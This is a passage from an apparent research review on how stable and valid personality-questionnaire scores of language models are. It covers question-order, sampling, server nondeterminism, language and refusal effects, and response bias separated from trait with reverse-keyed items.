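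### Personas and reasoning

PERSIST also told models to act as a Buddhist monk, a teacher, or a person with antisocial personality disorder or schizophrenia. Answers were less variable for the monk and the teacher than for the ordinary assistant, and more variable for the schizophrenia persona. The abstract reports significantly higher variability for "misaligned personas" in general, but the antisocial persona did not differ significantly from the assistant. The schizophrenia result is also hard to interpret because the researchers based the profile on diagnostic criteria that include disorganised thinking, so the models may have given erratic answers because they were playing the role faithfully.

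The reasoning experiment compared models that wrote out their reasoning before answering with models that answered at once. Reasoning made the answers more variable, and in the GPT-OSS models, variability rose with each increase in reasoning effort. Yet the models generally became more certain of the digit they finally gave, as measured by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability of the answer. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model produces different justifications in different runs, and that these lead to different conclusions. By the time the model reaches the digit, the text before it has largely determined the answer.

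These runs used temperature 0.6 because reasoning models work badly at 0. Both groups had the same setting, so the comparison is fair, but the spread comes from both question order and random sampling. A model that answers at once makes a single random draw for each question, while a model that reasons first may make hundreds. Reasoning increased the total spread, but finding out how much of the increase came from sampling would require repeated runs in one fixed order.

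### Earlier answers in the context

Question order cannot affect a model that answers every question in a fresh context. Tosato and colleagues measured the effect of conversation history by asking the paraphrased questions both this way and in a continuous conversation. With history, the four large models' answers varied less and the 19 smaller models' answers varied much more. A signed-rank test on only four models cannot give a p-value below 0.06, so the reported value below 0.001 must come from counting individual questions as separate cases. The result is good evidence about those four models but weak evidence about large models in general.

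Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, made a similar comparison with seven models and a 120-item Big Five questionnaire. They kept the questions in the same order and varied five factors: the temperature, the instructions, the wording of the questions, the wording of the options and the order of the options. Each factor had three variants, and the basic measure was the share of questions that received the same score under all three. The table gives this share, in per cent, for two of the five factors.

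| Model | Questions reworded, no history | Questions reworded, with history | Instructions reworded, no history | Instructions reworded, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 71.7 | 60.0 | 25.8 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54.2 | 85.0 | 52.5 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.5 | 65.0 | 45.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28.3 | 65.0 | 25.8 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.0 | 50.8 | 39.2 | 16.7 |
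| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 | 73.3 | 13.3 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54.2 | 63.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |

Including conversation history usually made the runs agree more, but it also changed the answers they agreed on. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo had clearly different Big Five profiles with and without it. A tester who looked only at consistency would prefer the version with history and could miss that the profile had changed.

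Sandhan and colleagues then altered the conversation history to show the neutral option as the answer to every earlier question. The models normally chose neutral for only two or three of the 120 questions. With the altered history, the two GPT models chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it every time. Gemini and Llama were also the most sensitive to question order, especially when all the questions about one trait were grouped together. Their consistency in a long questionnaire may come largely from copying their earlier answers.

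CAPE and PERSIST mostly agree where their designs are closest, even though CAPE's general finding that history steadies answers seems to contradict PERSIST's result for small models. When Sandhan and colleagues reworded the questions, history increased agreement in Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B and slightly reduced it in Llama 3.1 8B. The drop for the 8B model was five questions out of 120, which could be chance, but there was no gain. PERSIST also tested the 8B and 405B models. The sizes of most of the other CAPE models are not public, so those models can't help to locate a size threshold.

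Copying earlier answers could explain why history has opposite effects. If three runs begin with the same answers, copying will keep their later answers similar. If a rewording changes one early answer, copying can carry that change through the rest of the questionnaire. A larger model may be better at using the history as a guide to the scale without copying it. Neither study tested this explanation directly, though the results with falsified histories support part of it.

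It remains unclear whether a profile taken with history or without it better represents a model. Sandhan and colleagues tested this by having GPT models play 32 fictional characters, whose traits human raters had already scored. History reduced the average error from 6.9 to 6.5 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.7 to 6.4 for GPT-4-Turbo, while random answers had an error of 8.2. These gains are small and come from acted roles, so they do little to show which profile is right for an ordinary assistant. Testers can still choose the arrangement closest to how the model will be used and report that choice.

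### How much variation comes from sampling

PERSIST mostly removed random sampling, but it is present in nearly every conversation users have. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured its effect directly in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They gave 12 models ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle, and ran each prompt 100 times on each model at the provider's default settings. An automated scorer rated the originality of the 12,000 responses, and the researchers counted the ideas in each. They then divided the variation among its sources, using essentially the same statistical model as in the previous section.

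| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model-by-prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Within model | 10.56% | 33.70% |

The large prompt share for originality does not measure prompt sensitivity in this report's sense, because several of the prompts made a different request. One began by telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. Rephrasing the basic prompt, rearranging it or adding spelling mistakes made little difference to originality. Haase and colleagues acknowledge that the within-model share includes the effects of changes in server load and in the provider's software as well as random draws.

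Putting these components into the reliability formula gives a comparison between models based on one run of one prompt a reliability of 0.64 for originality and 0.54 for the number of ideas. Ten runs of that prompt raise the figures to 0.76 and 0.78, while one run of each of ten prompts raises them to 0.95 and 0.92. Repetition helps the number of ideas more because sampling affects it more, but spreading the runs over prompts is better for both. Nobody knows whether the shares of variance are similar for personality scores. They may differ, because a list of ideas can vary far more than an answer from 1 to 5.

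The evidence on temperature and personality is more limited. Sandhan and colleagues compared answers at temperatures 0.5, 1 and 1.5, without conversation history. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the same answer at all three for 90 per cent of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B for 40 per cent. Larger models were not always more stable, since Llama 3.3 70B reached 88 per cent and Llama 3.1 405B only 46. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) found that variation was fairly stable up to a temperature of 0.5 and unstable above it. But each model took the questionnaire only once at each temperature, so ordinary run-to-run variation could account for some of that pattern.

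Messing points out that doing more runs at one temperature does not remove the effect of choosing that temperature. A tester who wants a conclusion that holds at several temperatures has to test at each of them.

### Identical requests at temperature 0

Server load can change a model's output even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines measured the effect by asking a Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. The replies first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. When the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 replies were identical.

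A one-digit questionnaire answer is less likely than a long reply to change between identical runs, because it can change in only one place, and only if two digits are almost tied. Some answers still changed in CAPE's baseline, which repeated the same run three times at temperature 0. Without history, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer all three times for 84 per cent of the questions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo for 87 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B repeated every answer. PERSIST had no such baseline, so a small part of the spread it attributes to question order may come from the servers.

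Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, does not solve the problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls sampling and does not affect the numerical differences. Batching is one source of these differences, and prefix caching is another. With prefix caching, a server stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, so that no other request could affect them, and traced differences to prefix caching. Questionnaires are likely to trigger it because they usually repeat the same instructions before every item.

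Exact repetition slows a model down. In the Thinking Machines test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for SGLang, a widely used serving program. It also introduced a seed for each request so that replies can repeat even above temperature 0. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for exact repetition could cut the output of a whole batch by 56 per cent, which may be why few public services offer it.

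The slowdown is shrinking. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15 to 324 per cent more output than the earlier method by keeping the shape of each calculation constant. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that each token takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. These figures come from the methods' developers. All the methods require control of the server, which someone testing a commercial deployment from outside does not have.

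### What item-level spread implies for traits

Tosato and colleagues conclude in their published abstract that current models "lack the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency", but in the main text they write the more cautious "may lack". Both claims go well beyond what a standard deviation of 0.3 on single questions can support.

A model that answers 4 in nine of ten runs and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3. Tosato and colleagues warn that answers two or three standard deviations from the average could appear as sudden shifts in behaviour. In this example, that distance is 0.6 to 0.9 points, less than one step on the scale. Some questions vary more than this, but an average over 71 questions doesn't show how many.

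A trait score averages several questions, which cancels part of the variation. If a trait has $k$ items, each with standard deviation $s$, and the errors of any two items have correlation $\rho$ after reverse-keyed items are recoded, the standard deviation of the trait score is

$$s_{\text{trait}} = s\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

Agreeableness has nine items in the Big Five Inventory. With $s = 0.3$, the trait score has a standard deviation of 0.10 if the errors are independent, 0.22 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.30 if they are perfectly correlated. The errors may well be correlated in a continuous conversation, since one answer influences the next. But a general drift towards agreement would largely cancel out, because four of the nine items are reverse-keyed. Raising every answer by one point would raise the trait score by only 0.11. The stability of a trait therefore has to be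 measured from the trait scores themselves.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* shuffled the questions five times and compared scores on facets, which are narrower traits measured by three items each. All five results were identical for 61 per cent of the 9,000 facet scores, and the average gap between the highest and lowest was 0.22 points. A few scores were very unstable, with gaps of up to 2.67 points. The models were playing detailed personas, which may have made their answers steadier than an ordinary assistant's.

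In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) combined five sets of instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two option orders to make 2,500 versions of the test. GPT-3.5-Turbo's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 across these versions. Huang and colleagues called this satisfactory because people's scores have standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.9. Tosato and colleagues treated a similar number as a sign of instability, although theirs was for single questions, where a number of that size means less.

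The figure for people describes differences between individuals, while the figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo describes how one model varies across prompts. How well a single prompt can tell models apart also depends on how much the models differ. If they differed as much as people do, with a standard deviation of 0.7, a prompt-related standard deviation of 0.3 would give a single-prompt reliability of about 0.84. If they differed by only 0.3, the reliability would be 0.5, and a score from one prompt would distinguish them poorly.

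Temperature 0 can also exaggerate the effect of a prompt. Suppose one question order gives "agree" (scored 4) a probability of 51 per cent and "neutral" (scored 3) 49 per cent, and another order reverses the two. At temperature 0 the answers are 4 and 3, one point apart, but at temperature 1 they would average 3.51 and 3.49. PERSIST offers some support for this explanation, because questions with less certain answers tended to have a larger spread across runs (a correlation of 0.47). A tester who can see the probabilities can avoid the problem by using them to average over the options.

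As for architecture, Tosato and colleagues did not compare their models with a system of a fundamentally different design, or with people who had answered the same questions in 250 orders. Their results show that spread depends on model size and persona, and *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) found that fine-tuning reduced the standard deviation of Big Five scores by about 15 to 33 per cent. Fine-tuning changes the weights but not the architecture, so at least part of the instability comes from training.

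PERSIST gives good reason to distrust an answer to one question in one order, or a small difference between models that each took the test once. But its measure of spread does not separate order effects specific to one model from those all models share, and the shared effects cancel out when comparing models that were given the same orders. Two deployments' answers could both vary by 0.3 points on most questions, and the deployments could still differ by the same half point in agreeableness under nearly every order.

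## Repeated questionnaires given to deployed models

The best evidence that deployed models have reproducible and distinct profiles comes from Shao and colleagues, who tested nine models from six companies: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Kimi-K2. They used seven questionnaires with 157 items in total, which produced 20 scores. One questionnaire was a 50-item Big Five test, and the others covered moral values, thinking style, utilitarian judgement, excuses for wrongdoing, support for hierarchy between social groups, and pleasure in hurting others. They planned to give each model every questionnaire five times in Chinese and five times in English, for a total of 14,130 requests.

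The researchers sent each item as a separate request with no conversation history, so the model could not copy its earlier answers and question order could not affect them. They left the temperature at each provider's default, did not turn on any reasoning mode and limited each reply to 32 tokens. They told the model to answer as itself, from its "usual stable tendencies", and to reply N/A if an item had no stable counterpart in an AI. Several of these choices favour steady answers. In PERSIST, for example, models that reasoned before answering gave more varied answers.

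### How far the nine models differed

The models differed significantly on 19 of the 20 scores after correction for multiple tests, and on 18 in a rank-based test. Repeated profiles of the same model were also much closer together than profiles of different models.

A model's provider poorly predicted its profile. The two Claude models were nearly identical and the two GPT models were broadly similar, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite differed clearly in conscientiousness, emotional stability and several moral scores. Kimi-K2 scored highest on support for dominance and inequality. The largest differences between pairs of models involved Kimi-K2, so this one unusual model may account for much of the measured diversity.

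Shao and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify which model had produced a profile. They trained on four runs of each model in each language, tested on the remaining run, and repeated this until every run had served as the test. Using answers and N/A patterns together, the classifiers identified about 84 per cent of profiles correctly, or roughly 76 of 90, compared with ten expected by chance. This test is easier than it looks because the held-out run used the same wording as the other four, so the classifiers had already seen near copies of the profiles they had to recognise.

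In a harder test, the classifier learned from profiles in one language and identified models from profiles in the other. Its accuracy was 78 per cent from English to Chinese and 73 per cent from Chinese to English. This is the study's most impressive result, because most profiles remained recognisable across languages. But the 45 test profiles came from only nine models, and a classifier that always recognised seven of them and never the other two would also score 78 per cent.

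### What five runs can support

Five runs per model are enough to show that two models differ under one prompt if the gap between them is large compared with the variation between runs. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 points across runs, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.06 points, and a gap of 0.2 points is more than three times that.

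Five runs are a weak basis for estimating how much any one score varies. If their standard deviation is 0.1, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.29, even if the noise follows a bell curve. An answer that a model gives one time in ten will be missing from all five runs 59 per cent of the time. Shao and colleagues pool their stability figures over many items, which helps. But their ICCs leave out every item that a model failed to answer in any of the five runs, and those may well be the items where its answers vary most.

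The evidence for claims about groups of models is even weaker. Shao and colleagues compared the three models from Chinese providers with the other six. They rightly treated each model as one case and checked all 84 ways of choosing three models from nine. The smallest p-value this method can give is 1/84, or about 0.012. After their correction for 20 scores, a difference confined to four of the scores could not be significant, however large it was.

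The 19 significant differences also come from a single prompt, so they may not hold for other wordings.

### A second prompt, ten weeks later

Shao and colleagues did repeat the whole test with a second prompt, but at a different time. Prompt A ran from 10 to 17 April 2026 and Prompt B from 25 to 28 June. The observed change therefore has two parts:

$$B_{\text{June}} - A_{\text{April}} = \underbrace{(B_{\text{June}} - A_{\text{June}})}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{June}} - A_{\text{April}})}_{\text{time}}$$

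Nobody ran Prompt A in June, so the two parts cannot be separated. Even an unchanged score could result from two effects that cancelled out.

The two prompts also differed only slightly in wording. Prompt A describes the model as now completing a questionnaire, while Prompt B is a request to please complete one, and the sentence about choosing a single option differs slightly. The instructions about N/A, stable tendencies and role-play are identical. A model could pass this check and still answer very differently when the options are lettered or the scale is reversed, as ChatGPT and Llama 2 did in 2023.

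Even the size of the change is hard to interpret. Shao and colleagues averaged the absolute differences between matched runs under the two prompts. Like a profile distance, this average is above zero even when the prompts make no difference. If the noise is normally distributed, it would then be about 1.13 times the standard deviation across runs. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed relatively little between prompts, but they were also among the steadiest models from run to run, which by itself would lower their averages.

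### Language as a test condition

Switching between Chinese and English changed the shape of the profiles. On average, the models scored higher in Chinese on purity, loyalty, authority, dominance and extraversion, and lower on fairness, agreeableness, emotional stability and openness. GPT-5.4's profile changed least, while those of both Gemini models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 changed more.

The higher loyalty scores in Chinese are at least consistent with earlier work on GPT. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) found that GPT's answers in Chinese put more weight on ties to other people and on seeing things as a whole, while its answers in English were more independent and analytic.

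A 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science* used many more runs. According to Digital Trends, researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat, 30 times in each language. All five answered in English and Mandarin, and Le Chat also answered in French. Their self-descriptions were generally stable and favourable, but the scores shifted with language. Gemini, for example, scored as more conscientious and less prone to negative emotion in Mandarin. Press reports disagree about the exact scores, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

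Running the questionnaire 30 times instead of five cuts the standard error of a difference by about three-fifths, and reduces the chance of missing an answer given one time in ten from 59 to 4 per cent. Repetition does not explain why the answers changed, and the researchers could not separate the effect of language from that of training data, model design or the way the models interpreted the translated statements. A translated item may be a slightly different question, and more runs would not remove that difference. Using several independent translations of each item would show how much the answers depend on the translator.

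Language may also work as a cue about whom the model is talking to. *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used*, from the Open University of Catalonia (UOC), reports that ChatGPT's scores changed when it conversed in English with speakers from different countries, and that the changes followed national stereotypes. A cultural cue can therefore change the scores even when the language stays the same.

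Language also matters outside questionnaires, since Anthropic has reported differences between languages in real Claude conversations. If a company's English help desk seems more agreeable than its Chinese one, the tester should try each one in both languages before attributing the difference to the system prompts.

### Refusals and unanswered items

Shao and colleagues analysed missing answers as a form of behaviour, whereas most personality studies treat them as a nuisance. The models left 13.32 per cent of items unanswered, more in English (17.16 per cent) than in Chinese (9.48 per cent). The missing answers were concentrated on certain scales. On one of the two extraversion scales 36 per cent were missing, as were about 27 per cent for emotional stability and for loyalty. For dominance, moral disengagement and sadistic impulse, the rate was below 3.4 per cent. This may be because an assistant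 can reject cruelty without claiming to have feelings, but can't call itself the life of the party without implying that it has a social life.

These rates depend heavily on a retry rule. When a reply was empty, unreadable, a refusal or N/A, the software sent the same request again, up to five attempts in all, and kept the first valid answer. So the prompt offered N/A as a legitimate reply, but the software discarded it if any later attempt produced a number. If a model fails to answer an item with probability $q$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

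$$P(\text{recorded as unanswered}) = q^5$$

With up to five attempts per item, a model that declines an item half the time will appear to answer it 97 per cent of the time. The published failure rates therefore only loosely limit how often the models failed to answer on the first attempt. If a model never answers certain items and always answers the rest, its first-attempt failure rate equals the published one. If it is equally likely to decline every item, its first-attempt failure rate is the fifth root of the published one, the highest value possible under these assumptions.

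| Model | Unanswered after retries | Highest possible first-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.94% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.65% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.90% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.84% | 70% |
| Kimi-K2 | 20.26% | 73% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 21.03% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.81% | 82% |

GPT-5.4-mini finished with fewer than half as many gaps as GPT-5.4, but it could still have declined more items on the first attempt. Shao and colleagues kept the raw output of every attempt, so they could directly calculate the rate at which each model declined items on the first attempt.

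Missing answers can also change a trait score. Suppose a model's answers to four items are 5, 5, 3 and 3 after reverse-keying, which gives an average of 4. If it declines the last two items in another language, its average rises to 5 even though its other two answers are the same. Kimi-K2 left 34 per cent of items unanswered in English but only 6 per cent in Chinese, so its scores in the two languages come partly from different items. The study's item-by-item comparison of languages avoids this problem because it uses only items with a valid answer in both.

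Other researchers handle refusals differently. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, the software repeated each item until the model gave a valid number. This produces complete data but erases any record of refusals. Fedorinina and colleagues tested several prompts in advance, chose the one that produced the fewest refusals and the most valid responses, and left the remaining gaps in the data. GPT-OSS-20B's 17 missing responses were safety refusals or requests for more information about the user, whereas DeepSeek-R1 usually attempted the task, and its 53 gaps apparently came from formatting errors. Shao and colleagues' N/A category combines these cases, so a high rate may reflect refusals in one model and formatting errors in another.

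The pattern of gaps still helps to identify a model, but adding it to the scored answers raised the classifier's accuracy only from 81–83 per cent to about 84 per cent. The two probably contain much of the same information.

### Reliability across contexts, scales and time

Serapio-García and colleagues (2025) took another approach to testing reliability in a *Nature Machine Intelligence* study of 18 models. According to Gates Cambridge, a scholarship programme at the University of Cambridge, they gave each model a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and a shorter one, and placed the same set of contextual prompts before both. The two questionnaires agree if a context that raises extraversion on one also raises it on the other, which psychologists call convergent validity. Extraversion on the first should also correlate more strongly with extraversion on the second than with agreeableness or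 any other trait, which they call discriminant validity.

Larger models with instruction tuning, such as GPT-4o, gave reliable profiles that also predicted behaviour in other tasks. Smaller models and base models, which have no such tuning, answered inconsistently. The researchers could steer each trait through nine levels by changing the prompt, and the changes carried over into social media posts the models wrote.

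These correlations are good evidence that the scores can carry information beyond the questionnaire, but they concern a different kind of stability. Because the variation comes from the contexts, the correlations show that a model responds to a given context similarly on both tests. They do not show that the model has a steady profile without the context, since a model that could act any character perfectly would also produce very high correlations.

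Stability also depends on the scale. Fedorinina and colleagues gave 22 models Russian-language questionnaires, with three runs at each temperature setting. Personality scales such as the Big Five were very stable, while depression and anxiety scales were the least stable. The researchers compare this with people, whose symptoms also vary more than their traits. However, they measure instability as the standard deviation divided by the mean, which becomes very large when the mean is near zero. The highest value for DeepSeek-R1 was 223.6 per cent, exactly what five scores give if four are zero and the fifth is positive, so one mild symptom in one run would be enough to produce it. The contrast between traits and symptoms may be real, but it needs to be checked by comparing the variation in scale points.

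Few of these studies cover long periods. Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?* summarises an earlier study from the University of Novi Sad, in which Llama 3 and GPT-4o were more consistent over time than GPT-4 and Gemini. Psychologists in Mainz tested seven models ten times each and found relatively constant profiles, according to Mediafax's *Ce personalitate cred că au chatboții AI?*. Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) reports that they also retested one chatbot a day later and got very consistent answers. A one-day gap can rule out a temporary server problem but reveals little about the effects of updates.

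### The profile that most models share

Most assistants describe themselves in much the same way. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Chatbots with personality?* reports that the models it tested scored as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 human participants. *AI Psychometrics* had already called the Big Five profiles of six older English-language models "surprisingly homogeneous". Shao and colleagues compared their nine models with 603,322 people who had taken the same 50-item test online. The models' scores were generally higher and more tightly clustered on every trait except extraversion.

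Shao and colleagues attribute the common profile to similar training, in which developers tune their models to follow instructions, satisfy raters and avoid harm. A model trained to be helpful and calm will probably agree that it is helpful and calm. There is a separate dispute over whether such answers reflect a trait or just a habit of choosing the flattering option.

The one exception is Fedorinina and colleagues, who found high neuroticism in almost all of their 22 models. Their test used a different language and set of models from the others, and it presented each questionnaire whole, so the cause of the high scores is unclear. Still, the result suggests that emotional stability is not a fixed feature of chatbots that every test will find.

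When models share a profile, they differ less, so a larger share of the variation between their scores comes from how a particular prompt affects each one.

When scores vary little between runs, the remaining differences between models can also look large, as they do with *d*. Shao and colleagues used partial eta-squared, which divides the variation between models by the sum of that variation and the variation between runs. With their design, nine models whose averages have a standard deviation of 0.2 points would produce a value of about 0.95 out of 1 if the standard deviation between runs were 0.05 points.

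Scales on which assistants do not all give the approved answer would allow larger differences between them. In this study, scores varied more between models on the thinking-style questionnaire, which includes a second measure of extraversion. But the models left 17 per cent of its items unanswered, and several of its scores were among the least repeatable.

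## Whether questionnaire scores reflect traits or response habits

A model that tends to choose 4 whatever the statement will get steady scores on any questionnaire, and its scores will differ from those of a model that tends to choose 2. Neither set of scores is a good measure of agreeableness or neuroticism. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, estimated that most of the variation between models comes from habits of this kind.

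### Separating the trait from the bias

Their method relies on reverse-keyed items and starts from the raw answers, before any recoding. The answer of model $i$ to item $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the model's trait level, $b_i$ is its response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is error. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A high trait level therefore raises answers to forward items and lowers answers to reverse items, while a bias moves both in the same direction.

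Averaging over many items removes most of the error. The mean answer to forward items is then $F = \theta + b$, and the mean answer to reverse items is $R = 2m - \theta + b$. Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{F-R}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat b = \frac{F+R}{2} - m$$

If a model answers 4 to every item on a five-point scale, its means on the forward and reverse items are both 4, so its estimated trait level is 3, the midpoint, and its bias is 1. A tester who used only the forward items would give it a trait score of 4, while one who used only the reverse items would recode each 4 as a 2 and score it 2. On a neuroticism questionnaire, the same answers would make the model look anxious on the forward items and calm on the reverse items.

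If a share $p_r$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the ordinary trait score works out as

$$T = \theta + (1 - 2p_r)\,b$$

If a model favours one end of the response scale, that bias goes entirely into its score when no items are reverse-keyed and cancels out when half are. Meyer and colleagues use the term "response orthogonality" for how evenly a test balances the two kinds of item, so a fully orthogonal test has equal numbers of each. The same logic applies to choice tasks. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that favours the label B will appear risk-seeking.

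### How much of the variation is bias

The correlation between $F$ and $R$ across models shows which of the two dominates. If models differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it is positive. When trait and bias are independent and the remaining error is negligible, the covariance of the two means is $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$ and each has variance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2$, so

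$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

The second expression is the bias share. For neuroticism, the correlation was +0.68 across models, which gives a bias share of 84 per cent. Across people it was −0.82, which gives 9 per cent.

These figures come from a 300-item Big Five questionnaire that Meyer and colleagues gave to 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 open and 10 proprietary. They compared the results with existing data from 20,993 people. Each model answered every item once, in a fresh context and at temperature 0.

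| Trait | All 56 models | Without five constant responders | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people. Five small or mid-sized open models gave the same number to all 300 items. Without them, the formula still puts bias at about 78 to 87 per cent of the variation between models.

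The share of bias in the models' finished trait scores can be much lower than these percentages, because reverse items cancel some of the bias. The neuroticism scale has 33 forward and 27 reverse items, so only a tenth of the bias remains in the ordinary score. This reduces the variance of the bias to a hundredth, so bias would account for about 5 per cent of the variation in neuroticism scores. On a version with only forward items, it would account for the full 84 per cent. The objection to published profiles is therefore much stronger for one-sided questionnaires than for balanced ones.

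The share of variation due to bias also depends on how much the models' traits differ. Most assistants have much the same profile, so a bias makes up a larger share of the variation between them. For example, a bias with a standard deviation of 0.45 points would make up about 84 per cent of the variation between models whose trait levels had a standard deviation of 0.2, but 29 per cent between people whose trait levels had a standard deviation of 0.7.

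### Reliability without a trait

Psychologists usually check a scale by testing whether its items correlate across respondents. They commonly summarize this with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the average correlation between items and with the number of items. A value above 0.8 normally counts as good evidence that the items measure one thing.

A shared bias can produce the same result. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 instruments: the five Big Five scales and 24 measures of risk preference, which included questionnaires and choice tasks. For the models, the average correlation between items was lower on instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items (r = −0.95). The relationship was much weaker for people (r = −0.41). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the correlation between items fell to about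 zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one choice task.

The response model explains the pattern. If two items have the same keying, the trait and the bias each move both scores in the same direction, so either can make the items agree. If they have opposite keying, the trait still moves their recoded scores in the same direction, but the bias moves them in opposite directions.

A score from a balanced scale can still be useful when alpha is low, because alpha counts the bias as inconsistency even when it has cancelled out of the score. Suppose a scale has five forward and five reverse items, with a trait variance of 0.16, a bias variance of 0.84 and an error variance of 1 per item. Alpha would be 0.26, but 62 per cent of the variance in the trait scores would come from the trait. The near-zero values therefore show that trait differences are small compared with bias and error, not that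 they are absent.

Meyer and colleagues also checked several explanations. They varied whether earlier items stayed in the context, whether they used the model's written answer or the scores of the possible next tokens, and whether the options appeared in the usual order. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions, and models above and below 7.5 billion parameters gave nearly the same result. Many reverse-keyed items contain a negation, which models handle unreliably, but leaving out the negated items barely changed the Big Five correlations. The task of choosing between described gambles remains ambiguous because the position of the risky option was tied to whether the gamble involved gains or losses. A model that avoids risk with gains and seeks it with losses would therefore appear to have a position bias.

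### Which models the result covers

All the main results come from a single answer at temperature 0, which can exaggerate a bias just as it can exaggerate the effect of a prompt. Suppose a model gives "4" a probability of 40 per cent and "3" and "2" 30 per cent each on every item. At temperature 0 it will always answer 4, a bias of 1. With random sampling, its average answer would be 3.1, a bias of 0.1. Meyer and colleagues think sampling is unlikely to change much because the effects are so large. They may be right about the direction, since the pattern held when they read the token scores, but the 81 to 90 per cent could well be lower for models as people normally use them.

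The choice of models is a bigger limitation. The 46 open models have between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and half have no more than 7.5 billion. Among these models, bias declined only slightly with size, and the decline was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, which included three Claude and three GPT-5.4 models, were less biased than the open ones, and the difference was statistically significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion.

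Across the instruments with both kinds of item, an index of absolute bias averaged 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average human respondent. The human figure understates how biased individual people are, because those who tend to agree and those who tend to disagree cancel out when thousands of people are averaged, so the comparison with the median person is fairer to the models.

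Forward and reverse means were also positively correlated across the ten proprietary models, though less strongly. Ten models are too few to determine whether trait or bias dominates. A correlation of +0.3, for example, would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.4 to +0.8. The best-supported conclusion applies to small and medium-sized open models, but most people use large proprietary ones.

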